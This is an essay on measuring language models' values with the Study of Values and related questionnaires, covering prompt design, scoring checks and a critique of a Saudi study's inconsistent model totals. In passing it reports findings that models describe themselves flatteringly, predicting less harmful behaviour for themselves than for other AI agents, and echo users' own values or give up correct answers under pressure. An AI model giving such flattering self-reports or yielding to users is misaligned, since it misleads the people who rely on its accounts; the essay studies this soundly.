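Developers release new versions of a model under the same product name, so the name alone does not identify the model. Zhang and colleagues compared 106 models with respondents to the World Values Survey and found that successive versions in a family had different value profiles. A researcher who records only the name may get a different ranking six months later and be unable to tell why.

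The settings matter too. Chat apps may add the developer's instructions and notes from the user's earlier chats, so the developer's programming interface is safer. It also lets the researcher set the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. Many models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, doing so changed the scores for all ten of Schwartz's values, most of all hedonism (+0.056) and achievement (+0.047). These shifts are small compared with the effect of a direct instruction, which raised one model's power score from 0.44 to 0.85, but they could swap the ranks of two nearly tied domains.

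The Study of Values has been in print since 1931, so a model has probably met its questions in training. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, warn that a model may then reproduce memorized patterns. A researcher can check for this by asking the model, in a separate conversation after the last run, which domain each answer counts towards. If the model can recite the scoring key, the researcher could reword the questions, but this is difficult. When Han and colleagues had GPT-4o write answers that each expressed a particular value, only about 11 per cent of the answers succeeded. They instead had 681 people rate 520 answers, and kept those that people with a given value tended to agree or disagree with.

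The questionnaire should normally be given in the language the comparison group used. Researchers know little about how much language alone changes a model's ranking, because they have mostly used English. *VALCON* offers a hint from a different task, in which models wrote short exchanges that followed or broke a principle, then judged them without seeing the original instruction. DeepSeek-R1's judgements matched the intended label 98.5 per cent of the time in Chinese and 93.1 per cent in English, while GPT-5.1 scored above 99 per cent in both. A researcher can test for an effect by running the questionnaire in two languages, though any change in the order of the domains may come from the translation, as with the question about how to spend Sunday.

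### Wording the instruction

A model can give the same answers each time a questionnaire is repeated and still change most of them when the prompt changes slightly. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, gave four small models a 40-question questionnaire ten times. Mistral-7B gave the same answer to every question all ten times. After small changes to the prompt, however, it kept its original answer only 20.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent expected from choosing at random among the six possible answers.

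Larger models give steadier answers, but wording still affects them. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models a Schwartz questionnaire in five wordings. The scores typically varied between wordings by 9.3 per cent of their average. When the same models chose between courses of action in everyday dilemmas, the figure was only 2.5 per cent. Han and colleagues used three wordings, each with the answer options in both orders, and averaged the results. That seems a sensible minimum, but researchers should also publish the separate results, because an average can hide differences between wordings.

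The Study of Values asks about Sundays and careers, so a researcher may want to tell the model to answer as a person would. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) shows how such an instruction can affect the answers. Six models took a questionnaire on 19 values, 300 times for each of five prompts and at two temperatures. Under the plain prompt, GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, where people ranked it 16th, and caring for those close to oneself 18th, where people ranked it first.

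Another prompt told the model to answer as a person with one given value, such as protecting nature. The models' average rankings across these prompts correlated with the human ranking at 0.75 to 0.85. The values also rose and fell together much as they do in people. The value named in the prompt got the highest score, its neighbours on Schwartz's circle came next, and the opposite values fell.

Giving the model a persona is useful for simulating a varied group of people, but it spoils a measurement of the model's own values. If a researcher asks for the answers of a devout person, the religious domain will come first because the researcher put it there, and the other five scores will probably shift as well. Even an instruction as vague as "answer as a typical adult" produces answers based on the model's picture of adults. The safest instruction explains how to divide the points without saying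 who is answering.

### Conversations and the order of answers

Each complete run of the questionnaire needs a new conversation, because a model's answers depend on everything earlier in the conversation. Du and colleagues had a second copy of each model argue against the first copy's choices, and Llama-3-8B changed its choice in 91.9 per cent of dilemmas after a single round. A second run in the same conversation is therefore not an independent measurement, and it will probably agree with the first more closely than a separate run would.

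Within a run, a researcher can send the questions all in one message or one at a time. Rozen and colleagues tried both with the Llama models and found no significant difference. Some researchers give every question its own conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Students answer all 45 questions of the Study of Values in one sitting, so using one conversation per run is closer to how they take it. A smaller batch of runs with a separate conversation for each question would show whether the six totals depend on this choice.

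Models can also favour an option because of its position in the list. Llama-3-8B tended to pick the second option regardless of its content, and when Du and colleagues shuffled the options, the model kept its original choice of action only 44.6 per cent of the time. Switching the labels between numbers and letters had much less effect.

The Study of Values partly protects against position bias. Part I repeats every pair of domains in reverse order, so a model that always gave 3 points to the second answer would score 15 in every domain, and its real preferences would show only in Part II. A model that always preferred the domains in the same order would normally have totals 12 points apart from one domain to the next, but this bias would shrink the gaps to 6. Position bias in Part I therefore makes a model look more indifferent without favouring any domain. In Part II it could favour some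 domains, so the researcher should shuffle the four answers in every run and record which answer belongs to which domain.

### Keeping the ranking questions whole

In Part II, the respondent ranks all four answers to each question, whereas in many tests of language models the model gives only a single letter. Asking only for the favourite loses three of the six pairwise comparisons in each question. If the favourite gets 4 points and the other answers get none, the total for a run also drops from 240 to 150.

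Changing a questionnaire's format may change how models rank. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, measured the same tendencies with rating scales and with four-option scenarios. The models' rankings under the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07.

Splitting each question into six pairs keeps all the comparisons, but the answers may be circular, with beauty above truth, truth above power and power above beauty. It is better to show the four answers together and ask the model to list their letters from most to least preferred. The scoring program can then award 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Asking for letters instead of scores also avoids confusion with the 1931 edition, which gave 1 to the favourite.

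The program should check each question first, since some faults leave the total at exactly 240, and then check the total for each run. An average over many runs is not enough, because one run with a missing question in Part II lowers the average total of thirty runs by only a third of a point.

| Fault | Run's total | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| One question missing in Part I | 237 | The total |
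| One question missing in Part II | 230 | The total |
| 3 points and 1 point for the two answers in Part I | 241 | The total |
| 4, 4, 1 and 1 in Part II | 240 | Checking that each rank occurs once |
| 1 for the favourite throughout Part II | 240 | Asking for letters in order of preference |
| Shuffled answers scored in their printed order | 240 | A made-up answer sheet with known scores |

As a last check, the researcher can score the answers a perfectly consistent person would give. The six totals should be 70, 58, 46, 34, 22 and 10.

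### Refusals and indifference

Outright refusals can be very rare. Contreras collected 258,097 answers from 25 models under a strict answer format, and his program could read 99.96 per cent of them. But he asked mostly about habits such as caution and wordiness, and questions about God or power may well draw more refusals.

An unreadable answer is not necessarily a refusal, but a carelessly written program might count it as one. In Du and colleagues' persuasion test, Qwen2.5-7B's first answer did not start an exchange for 42.5 per cent of the questionnaire items. The answers they examined had missing phrases or Chinese punctuation, or were in the wrong language.

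The researcher should decide before the first run how to handle missing answers. A reasonable rule is to repeat the run in a new conversation with the same wording, up to a fixed number of times. Rewording only the questions the model refused would mean testing it differently on those questions than on the rest.

The old rule for blank questions, which divides the points equally, can be misleading when a model refuses to answer. Suppose a model refuses every question that has a religious answer. It gets 15 religious points from Part I and 25 from Part II, for a total of 40, which is the average for the six domains. A reader would take this for a moderate interest in religion, so the scores should appear with the number of refusals for each domain.

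Forced choice also hides a model's indifference between values. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values in pairs and allowed them to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Depending on the model, between 48 and 100 per cent of the answers were neutral. If forced to choose, the same models would have produced complete rankings.

The Study of Values has no neutral answer, and adding one would break the scoring. A researcher can still run a separate version with a neutral answer and report how often the model chooses it. If the model splits the points 2 and 1 on nearly every question in Part I of the original, its ranking rests on weak preferences, even if every run gives the same order.

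### How many runs, and what to report

Repeating the questionnaire with the same wording reduces chance error but not the error from a peculiar wording. Suppose a domain's score typically varies by 3 points between wordings and by 2 points between runs with the same wording. Fifty runs with one wording leave an error of √(9 + 4/50), or about 3 points. Ten runs with each of five wordings, also fifty in total, leave an error of √(9/5 + 4/50), or about 1.4 points. At temperature zero, repeated runs are nearly identical, so the researcher has to vary the wording and the order of the answers to learn more.

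Huang, Qin and colleagues used five wordings and ran each one ten times. Contreras asked each question 30 times in the same wording, and the models' scores from different runs correlated at .965 or higher. Fifty runs should be enough for most purposes if they include several wordings.

Thirty runs of one model show only how much that model's answers vary, whereas the answers of thirty students also reflect differences between people. A significance test that treats each run as a separate person will make small differences look far more certain than they are. Contreras avoided this by weighting the runs so that each model counted once.

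A published ranking should come with the model's exact version, the dates, the settings, the full instructions in the original language and the edition of the questionnaire. It should also give the six average scores, their spread between runs and between wordings, and the numbers of refusals, repeats and discarded runs. Kendall's *W* measures how closely the rankings from different runs agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. A *W* of 1 means that the model gave the same ranking every time, which Mistral-7B could also have done.

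### Wavering and resistance

Zhang and colleagues report that models give inconsistent answers to subjective questions yet resist correction. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times, at a low temperature, which emoji went with each message. The five answers were not all the same for more than half of the messages, though the same models were highly consistent on mathematical problems.

This experiment by itself provides little evidence about values, because choosing an emoji is not a value judgement. Zhang and colleagues also asked the models 242 survey questions in 625 invented situations. Pressure from social norms significantly changed the scores for eight of the ten values, and pressure from a social hierarchy changed six. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most easily, while those for universalism and benevolence hardly changed.

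There is less evidence that some values resist instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested two small models to see which values an instruction could shift and which needed further training. In a second set of data, an instruction alone was enough in 17 of 20 cases. The exceptions were tradition in both models and security in one. Their method had predicted that eight of the 20 cases would need more than an instruction, but only two of those eight did.

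Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of the 16 values, followed by dilemmas to decide. Including the ranking did not reliably bring a model's choices closer to it, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it.

A language model's answers to a values questionnaire can vary from run to run while their average stays the same, even when a prompt asks the model to favor a particular value. A single run therefore can't show whether the model consistently leans toward some values or answers at random.

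### What the answers measure

The weakest claim about a ranking is that the model's answers follow a pattern, such as favouring knowledge over power in most wordings. A stronger claim is that the model has a disposition to act, meaning that it tends to do certain things in certain circumstances, including ones nobody has tried. The strongest is that it has a value in Spranger's sense, which gives a whole life its direction and makes the other five domains serve it.

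Recent studies give little reason to infer a disposition from a model's pattern of answers, even when a careful set of runs has established the pattern. Contreras gave 25 models 300 questions about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing doubtful requests. The answers formed five reliable groups. He then collected 2,500 ordinary responses from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of them. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the ratings at only .09 on average.

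Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of .40, though with 25 models even that could be due to chance. The correlation for caution was −.14, although the raters agreed fairly well about which models were cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether such descriptions are about the model at all. They had models predict their own behaviour in nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was .04, rising to .24 when the models saw the exact test questions. Models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well (.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better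 (.35).

If each model mostly describes a typical AI assistant when it answers the questionnaire, similar value rankings don't show that the models behave alike, and different rankings may reflect different ideas of what a typical assistant is like.

Models also described themselves flatteringly, predicting harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in general. This bias would probably raise the social score and lower the political one in the Study of Values, because helping people sounds better than ruling them.

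Allport and Vernon tried to make competing answers in the Study of Values equally attractive, but they wrote them for Americans around 1930. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) updates this idea with a forced-choice test that matches statements by how desirable they sound. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of 100 personality statements, and their average ratings correlated at .993. A researcher could have models rate the 120 answers in the Study of Values the same way. If the domains with the most desirable answers also rank highest, the ranking may reflect only how good the answers sound.

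People don't always act on their answers either. Huang, Qin and colleagues compared answers to a questionnaire with choices in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. The two correlated at .32 for ten models and .41 for 47 people. Much of the gap between answers and choices may therefore come from the measures, because agreeing with a description of a person is a different task from choosing an action.

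The size of the gap between a model's stated values and its choices also depends on whether the test allows neutral answers. In Mahajan and colleagues' study, one large Llama model's stated ranking correlated with its choices in dilemmas at about 0.2. When the model could answer neutrally while stating its values, so that only its clear preferences counted, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When neutral answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models because so few clear choices remained.

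None of these studies used Spranger's domains, so a model's score on the theoretical domain might still predict something, such as how often it explains more than the user asked for. That would need to be tested before anyone relied on it.

### Values inferred from what models do

Researchers can study a model's behaviour instead of asking it to describe itself. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that appeared to guide one of Claude's responses. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 44 per cent that called for judgement rather than facts. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of these, professionalism in 22.9 per cent and transparency in 17.4 per cent.

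Most of the other values depended on the subject. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" mainly in advice about relationships and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. It also repeated users' own values in about 20 per cent of cases when it supported what they wanted, compared with 1.2 per cent when it strongly resisted. A repeated value is poor evidence of what Claude values, because another user would have prompted a different one. The conversations in which Claude strongly resisted, about 3 per cent of the total, are more informative because it was more likely to state its values openly, often honesty or the prevention of harm.

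Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned the labels, mostly to its own conversations, and human reviewers agreed with 98.8 per cent of those they checked. But "helpfulness" fits almost any conversation with an assistant, so it is an easy label to agree with. Huang, Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training may dispose it to find helpfulness.

Counting values does not show which of them wins when two conflict. Tim, the author of an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, used 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. The questions come from *Stress-testing model specs* (2025), and cover 3,302 values. A grading program scored how strongly each response expressed either value, and Tim turned the results into a ranking for each model with the Bradley–Terry method, which is also the basis of chess ratings. Each value gets a strength θ, and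 the probability that value A beats value B is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θA − θB))).

For Grok-4, "dramatic craft" had a strength of 3.69 and "narrative restraint" had −3.41, so drama should win more than 99.9 per cent of comparisons between the two. For GPT-4.1-mini, the gap was 1.73, so drama should win about 85 per cent.

Tim then held back a tenth of the questions and tried to predict their results from the rest. The predictions were right 88.1 per cent of the time for Grok-4, 85.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 62.4 per cent for o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. This method therefore found a fairly definite order of priorities in some models and hardly any order in others.

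Tim also tested whether the rankings held up in longer conversations, where another model played the user. For twenty pairs of values, the higher-ranked value came out ahead more often than chance, though less clearly for GPT-4.1-mini. These pairs had large predicted differences, which made the test easier. A ranking can predict how a model writes a story without predicting when it will refuse to help. When Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values, this generally did not change whether the model refused. He suggests that training may instil something like firm rules that override other values.

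### Whether a model can have values

The case for calling these patterns a model's values starts with how we judge people. We can only infer Marta's values from what she does, and we would still say she had values if her questionnaire matched her choices at only .41. If a model's priorities predict new choices and persist across settings, refusing to call them values can look like prejudice. Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as a stable structure of preferences across contexts, and by that definition a model such as Grok-4 has at least some values.

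Marta's choices are better evidence of her values than consistent answers are. She twice turned down a better-paid job for the sake of her patients, and then had to live on the lower wage. A model gives up nothing when it ranks helping above earning on a questionnaire. It may also give the opposite answer when a user asks it to speak as a banker, and neither answer is insincere in the way that Marta's would be if she did the same.

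Ye, Jin and colleagues treat a model's scores as a "synthetic behavioral manifestation", meaning a regular pattern in what the model produces, so they do not have to assume that it experiences anything. They also ask whether a word such as "values" means the same thing for models as for people, a property psychologists call construct equivalence. A test can be perfectly reliable for both models and people without answering this question.

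Spranger's definition is harder to meet, although an assistant such as Claude comes close in the social domain. In Spranger's social type, the other domains serve the good of other people. An assistant similarly explains science, drafts budgets and writes poems for the sake of the person who asked. If Claude is trying to help in nearly everything it does, one could argue that helpfulness gives its activity a single direction.

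But a job can have the same effect. A waiter may attend to his guests all evening without caring about any of them, and we find out by watching him after work. A model has no time after work, so we can't see what it would do if nobody asked it for anything. That leaves us without the behavior we need to answer the question that usually identifies the social type, whether he would be glad if somebody else gave the help. Spranger also described the social type by love and the religious type by an experience of the highest value. We can't learn from a questionnaire whether models experience anything, and if they don't, they cannot have values in Spranger's sense, however steady their answers are.

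Ranking the domains can still make sense for something that has no experiences. Readers of the Sherlock Holmes stories would put the theoretical domain first for Holmes and could defend that ranking from the text, although nobody holds those values. A model's usual character may be similar. Holmes advises only other characters, but real people act on what a model tells them, so a model's dispositions matter whether or not anyone holds its values.

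## How three language models and Saudi students ranked the six domains

In April 2026 Sufyan and colleagues reported that three language models ranked the theoretical domain first and the religious last, while students at a Saudi university ranked the religious domain first. This rough contrast is probably real for at least one of the models. But the models' published scores do not add up to 240, as they should, and two of the three totals are too far short to tell how large the differences are.

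### Who answered, and how

The students were studying psychology, teaching methods or educational administration in the College of Education at King Khalid University in Abha. Of the 214 students, 134 were men and 80 were women; 67 were undergraduates, 66 were master's students and 81 were doctoral students. They took an Arabic version of the Study of Values derived from a translation published in Cairo in 1959. When 60 students took it twice, two months apart, the correlations between their two sets of scores ranged from .86 for the aesthetic domain to .96 for the theoretical.

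The models were OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Between 1 December 2024 and 30 January 2025, the researchers gave them the same Arabic questions through the companies' websites, seven times for o1 and five times for each of the others. They started a new conversation for every run. They asked one question at a time, with two answers marked A and B, and told the model to reply with a single letter. If it wrote anything else, they repeated the question with a reminder. If that failed, they counted the answer as missing and left it out of the score.

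All three companies have since replaced these models, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer ones. Recent studies tend to use other lists of values. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, tabulates several recent tests, including one that used Schwartz's full 57-item survey on 30 models from ten developers.

Two of the three models gave fairly steady rankings. Kendall's *W* was 0.80 for o1 and 0.84 for DeepSeek-V3, but only 0.45 for Gemini 2.0. For five random rankings, *W* would average 0.20. The two least similar Gemini runs had a rank correlation of −.06, which means their orders were almost unrelated. All the runs used the same instruction, so these figures don't show how much a different wording would have changed the rankings.

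These are the published averages, with the students' standard deviations in brackets. The last row adds them up.

| Domain | Students | o1 | Gemini 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 42.90 (7.45) | 57.00 | 40.20 | 37.00 |
| Economic | 40.86 (7.13) | 29.57 | 25.20 | 20.80 |
| Aesthetic | 33.39 (7.88) | 33.86 | 27.20 | 27.80 |
| Social | 37.75 (6.18) | 47.00 | 29.00 | 26.00 |
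| Political | 41.49 (6.60) | 35.14 | 28.80 | 27.40 |
| Religious | 43.61 (8.86) | 26.00 | 23.40 | 11.80 |
| Total | 240.0 | 228.6 | 173.8 | 150.8 |

### The students

The students' scores add up correctly, and their order was religious, theoretical, political, economic, social, aesthetic. The religious domain led the theoretical by only 0.71 of a point. The chance error in that gap is between 0.8 and 1 point, depending on how the two scores correlate, so the two domains are practically tied. If the scores follow a normal curve, about 52 per cent of the students ranked the religious domain above the theoretical. The article's title refers to "religious priority in humans", but so small a lead is weak evidence for that claim.

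Sufyan and colleagues had expected the social domain to rank near the top, but it ranked fifth. This is a little surprising because the students were training to teach or counsel others, though a strong wish to help one's pupils may not show up as a preference for good causes in general.

Men scored higher than women in the theoretical domain and lower in the religious domain. Both differences go the same way as in the American norms but are much smaller. Sex accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in theoretical scores and 2 per cent in religious scores. The religious result is statistically weak (*p* = .031). With six domains tested for the effects of both sex and academic level, at least one result that strong would turn up by chance nearly a third of the time.

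Doctoral students scored 4.33 points higher than undergraduates in the theoretical domain and 4.24 points lower in the aesthetic. Every student's scores add up to the same total, and these two differences almost cancel out, so doctoral students may care more about knowledge, less about beauty, or both. The article treats the differences as two separate findings and suggests that students come to care more about research and less about beauty as they advance. But it compared two different groups of people, and those who stay at university for a doctorate probably liked knowledge more to begin with. Any conclusion about undergraduate women in particular would rest on eleven students.

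### Totals that cannot be right

In the published table, o1 scores higher than Gemini in all six domains. This cannot happen if scoring is complete and every respondent's scores add up to the same total. Sufyan and colleagues describe o1's lead in the theoretical and social domains as "very large advantages", both more than two standard deviations of the students' scores. They suggest that ChatGPT may have a better "value balance", but a lead in every domain shows only that o1 received more points overall.

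A rough correction is to express each score as a share of its model's own total.

| Domain | Students | o1 | Gemini 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 17.9% | 24.9% | 23.1% | 24.5% |
| Economic | 17.0% | 12.9% | 14.5% | 13.8% |
| Aesthetic | 13.9% | 14.8% | 15.7% | 18.4% |
| Social | 15.7% | 20.6% | 16.7% | 17.2% |
| Political | 17.3% | 15.4% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| Religious | 18.2% | 11.4% | 13.5% | 7.8% |

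The main contrast between the models and the students remains when scores are compared as shares of total points. All three models gave the theoretical domain between 23 and 25 per cent of their points, compared with 18 per cent for the students, and gave the religious domain between 8 and 13 per cent, again compared with 18. The differences between the models mostly disappear. For example, o1's theoretical score was 20 points above DeepSeek's, but their shares are nearly equal. DeepSeek still has the lowest religious share, but that could depend on which answers are missing.

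Using shares adjusts for how many points are missing, but not for which domains they are missing from. This hardly matters for o1, which lost only 11.4 points per run. Even if all of them belonged to the religious domain, its religious score would be 37.4, still well below the students' 43.6 and its own scores for knowledge and helping. DeepSeek lost 89 points per run, enough to raise any one of its six scores to the maximum of 70. So if the recorded points are right, o1's scores support the contrast with the students, while the other two models' scores are only compatible with it.

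### Effect sizes that do not match the table

The article also reports standardized differences between the students and the models as a group, calculated with the students' standard deviation. Anyone can recalculate them by averaging the 17 runs. A negative difference means the models scored lower.

| Domain | Average of 17 runs | *d* from the table | *d* as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 46.2 | 0.44 | 1.22 |
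| Economic | 25.7 | −2.13 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Aesthetic | 30.1 | −0.42 | about 0.85 |
| Social | 35.5 | −0.36 | about 0.55 |
| Political | 31.0 | −1.59 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Religious | 21.1 | −2.55 | 2.21 |

The figures differ in all six domains. On the published averages, the models' lead over the students in the theoretical domain is modest and comes entirely from o1, because Gemini and DeepSeek both scored below the students. The large economic and political gaps result partly from the missing points, so they can't be taken at face value either.

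Sufyan and colleagues give the models' ranking as theoretical, social, aesthetic, political, economic and religious. This order doesn't match the table either. The political domain ranks above the aesthetic for both o1 and Gemini, and in the average of all 17 runs. For DeepSeek, the aesthetic domain ranks second and the social fourth.

Oddly, the reported effect sizes fit the reported order. Converted back into averages, they give six scores of about 52, 41, 40, 39.5, 39 and 24, with a total of about 235. This assumes that the models scored above the students in the social and aesthetic domains and below them in the economic and political. The fit may be a coincidence, since we had to guess those four directions. But the authors may have calculated the order and the effect sizes from a nearly complete set of scores and the table from a faulty one. In that case the reported 1.22 could be about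 right. The authors offer to share their raw data, which should show whether this is what happened.

### Where the points may have gone

The explanations that follow are inferences from the totals. The obvious one is that the models left some questions unanswered. Over its seven runs, o1 lost 80 points, the same number it would have lost by leaving eight four-answer questions blank. To lose as many points as it did, DeepSeek would have had to leave blank about nine of the fifteen four-answer questions in every run, or nearly all of the thirty two-answer questions. That many failures would be surprising, because the model only had to write one letter.

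The question format is another possible explanation. The article says that each question had "two alternatives", but fifteen have four. If the researchers gave points only to the favourite in these questions, a run would total 150, close to DeepSeek's 150.8 but not an exact match. The same rule could not produce o1's 228.6.

Refusals could explain the pattern better if they were concentrated on religion. The twenty questions with a religious answer are together worth 130 points. If a model refused seven of the ten in each part and was indifferent among the answers to the other six questions, it would lose 91 points and have a religious score of 12. DeepSeek lost 89 points and scored 11.8. A model that refused half of the twenty questions and was indifferent on the rest would lose 65 points and score 20. Gemini lost 66 and scored 23.4. Religion would come last for both hypothetical models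 even though neither had preferred another answer to a religious one. The figures could match by accident, and the article does not identify which answers were missing. But if this is what happened, religion came last for Gemini and DeepSeek because the scoring treated their refusals to discuss it as rejections.

Even with complete totals, the A-or-B format would have made the models look more extreme than the students. A student who slightly prefers knowledge in all ten of its two-answer questions gives it 2 points each time, for a total of 20. A model with the same preferences can only write the letter for knowledge, so if that letter earns 3 points, knowledge gets 30. Similarly, if both slightly disfavour religion, it gets 10 points from the student and none from the model. Ten points is about 4 per cent of the total, so in the extreme case the format alone could account for more than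 half of the models' lead in the theoretical share.

### An earlier test with a different result

Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ValueBench*, had already scored language models on the six domains, as a small part of a test that drew on 44 questionnaires. They used the 2003 edition of the Study of Values, but had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each answer as a yes-or-no question from somebody seeking advice. For instance, a statement in another of the questionnaires, that a regular routine makes life more enjoyable, became a question about whether a regular routine would make life more enjoyable. The models replied freely in up to 50 words, and GPT-4 Turbo then rated each reply from 0 for a clear no to 10 for a clear yes.

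| Model | Theoretical | Social | Religious | Economic | Aesthetic | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.60 | 7.15 | 6.70 | 6.05 | 6.25 | 5.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.30 | 6.15 | 6.10 | 6.30 | 5.50 | 5.45 |
| Llama-2 7B | 7.25 | 7.15 | 7.15 | 6.80 | 6.45 | 5.65 |
| Llama-2 70B | 7.70 | 7.75 | 6.30 | 6.45 | 6.80 | 5.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.20 | 7.80 | 7.15 | 6.75 | 6.90 | 6.05 |
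| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.50 | 6.90 | 5.95 | 6.70 | 6.15 | 6.20 |
| Average | 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.7 |

The theoretical domain came first or tied for first in five of the six models, and the social domain was usually close behind. This agrees with the Saudi study, even though the models, language and format differed. The religious domain, however, came third on average and was last only for Mixtral, by 0.2 of a point.

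These are absolute scores, so a model could encourage religion without discouraging anything else, and perhaps it would encourage almost anything respectable that a user proposed. The gaps are also small, and each model answered only once, at a setting that removes randomness. GPT-4 Turbo graded its own replies along with the others. A sociology student who checked 100 pairs of replies agreed with it 80 per cent of the time about which reply leaned further towards yes, so its errors could be as large as some of the gaps between domains. No people took the reworded test, so we can't tell from it whether the models favour knowledge more than people do. But it is a reason to doubt that language models put religion last whenever someone asks them about it.

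### Explaining the religious gap

If we take the published scores at face value, the gap between the students and the models could come from the students, from how companies train models, or from a model's tendency to avoid claiming a religious faith.

The students account for some of the gap, because they live in a country where religion is part of law, schooling and the working week. A different human group would have produced a different gap. The men in Hurka's study of Canadian business students gave the religious domain 12.6 per cent of their points, less than Gemini did and only slightly more than o1. The models' theoretical share is more unusual, since no human group in the tables above gave that domain much more than 18 per cent on average.

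However, the choice of students cannot explain why the models ranked the religious domain last, because the models' rankings did not depend on the students.

Sufyan and colleagues favour training as the explanation. They think the models reflect priorities common in science and technology, particularly in the West, though they note that nobody outside the companies knows what the training data contain. This is plausible, but a study of three finished models can't test it. Ren and colleagues' results allow a crude check on one stage of training, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape how it replies. The GPT and Llama models had gone through this stage and the two Mistral models had not, but the average religious score was 6.6 in both groups. With so few models this proves little, but it gives no sign that this stage makes models less religious.

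Models from the same company may also differ in their attitude to religion. The investor Tunguz describes a chart in *The Economist* that places models on a map of the world's values, where one axis runs from traditional and religious to secular. Most of the models cluster in the secular part that also stresses self-expression. But two DeepSeek models, R1 and V4 Flash, lie at opposite ends of the religious axis, and R1 nearly matches OpenAI's GPT-4o. A ranking for DeepSeek-V3 is therefore a poor guide to how its successors would answer.

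Reluctance to profess a faith would particularly affect answers to the religious questions. A model that says it would choose a sermon over a concert seems to claim that it worships, whereas preferring a scientific discovery to a profit doesn't claim much about the model itself. Ren and colleagues reworded their questionnaires partly because models tended to answer questions about themselves by saying that, as an AI, they had no such traits. When models had to advise somebody else, the religious domain rose to third place, as we'd expect if they avoid professing a faith but will recommend one. The two studies differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

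The direct test would be to give one model both versions of the religious questions and publish its refusals separately. A questionnaire designed to study religion would also help. *Measuring Spiritual Values and Bias of Large Language Models* (2024) used one from the Pew Research Center that sorts people by belief, practice and sources of meaning instead of by denomination. Its classes range from "Sunday Stalwarts" to the "Solidly Secular", and the "Spiritually Awake" class might fit Spranger's immanent mystic.

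### Ten newer models and 50,116 Europeans

A much larger study from Ghent University takes a different approach to religious people and language models. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel who had answered the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. The researchers asked each model the survey's questions on values and opinions 20 times in English and used its most common answer to each.

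They then calculated how closely each person agreed with each model. For each question, they divided the distance between the two answers by the number of possible answers and subtracted the result from 1. If a person chooses 2 on a six-point scale and the model chooses 5, their agreement is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. They averaged these values over the questions that every model had answered to get a score between 0 and 1. The overall average ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model.

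Religious people agreed with the models less than non-religious people did, and Muslims agreed least of all the social groups, at 0.035 below the average. Among the denominations, Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians agreed least and Protestants most, with a gap of 0.051. These differences are small. On a six-point scale, 0.035 means that the average Muslim's answer was about a fifth of a step further from the model's than the average respondent's was. Agreement varied more by country, with a gap of 0.090 between Sweden, the highest, and Bulgaria, the lowest. Some of the gap between denominations may be due to differences between countries, since most Bulgarians with a religion are Orthodox.

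The questions are also a limited measure of Spranger's religious domain. They cover trust, politics, climate change, the roles of men and women, the rights of gay people and 21 descriptions of personal values, but none is about God or prayer. Wightman and colleagues think the questions on gender and same-sex couples may explain the result, because most of the models refused to answer them or answered in favour of equal rights. A devout person who supports gay adoption might agree with the models quite closely. So the study supports the view that current models answer less like religious Muslims than like most other Europeans, but it does not show that the models value religion less.

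In the European data, people with more education agreed with the models more, and agreement rose noticeably between a master's degree and a doctorate. In Abha, doctoral students had the higher theoretical scores, and some of them ranked the theoretical domain first, as the models did. How much a group of students differs from the models may therefore depend partly on how long the students have been at university.

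In the Ghent figures, the rate of refused or invalid answers also varied widely, from 0.8 per cent for Mistral Large to 4.6 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 20.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The models tended to refuse the same questions, mostly on controversial subjects. If o1, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 behaved at all similarly, their missing answers would not have been spread evenly over the six domains.

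### What the authors concluded

Sufyan and colleagues say their results broadly support their predictions. They sensibly refuse to treat the models' "values" as convictions, and that choice doesn't depend on the arithmetic.

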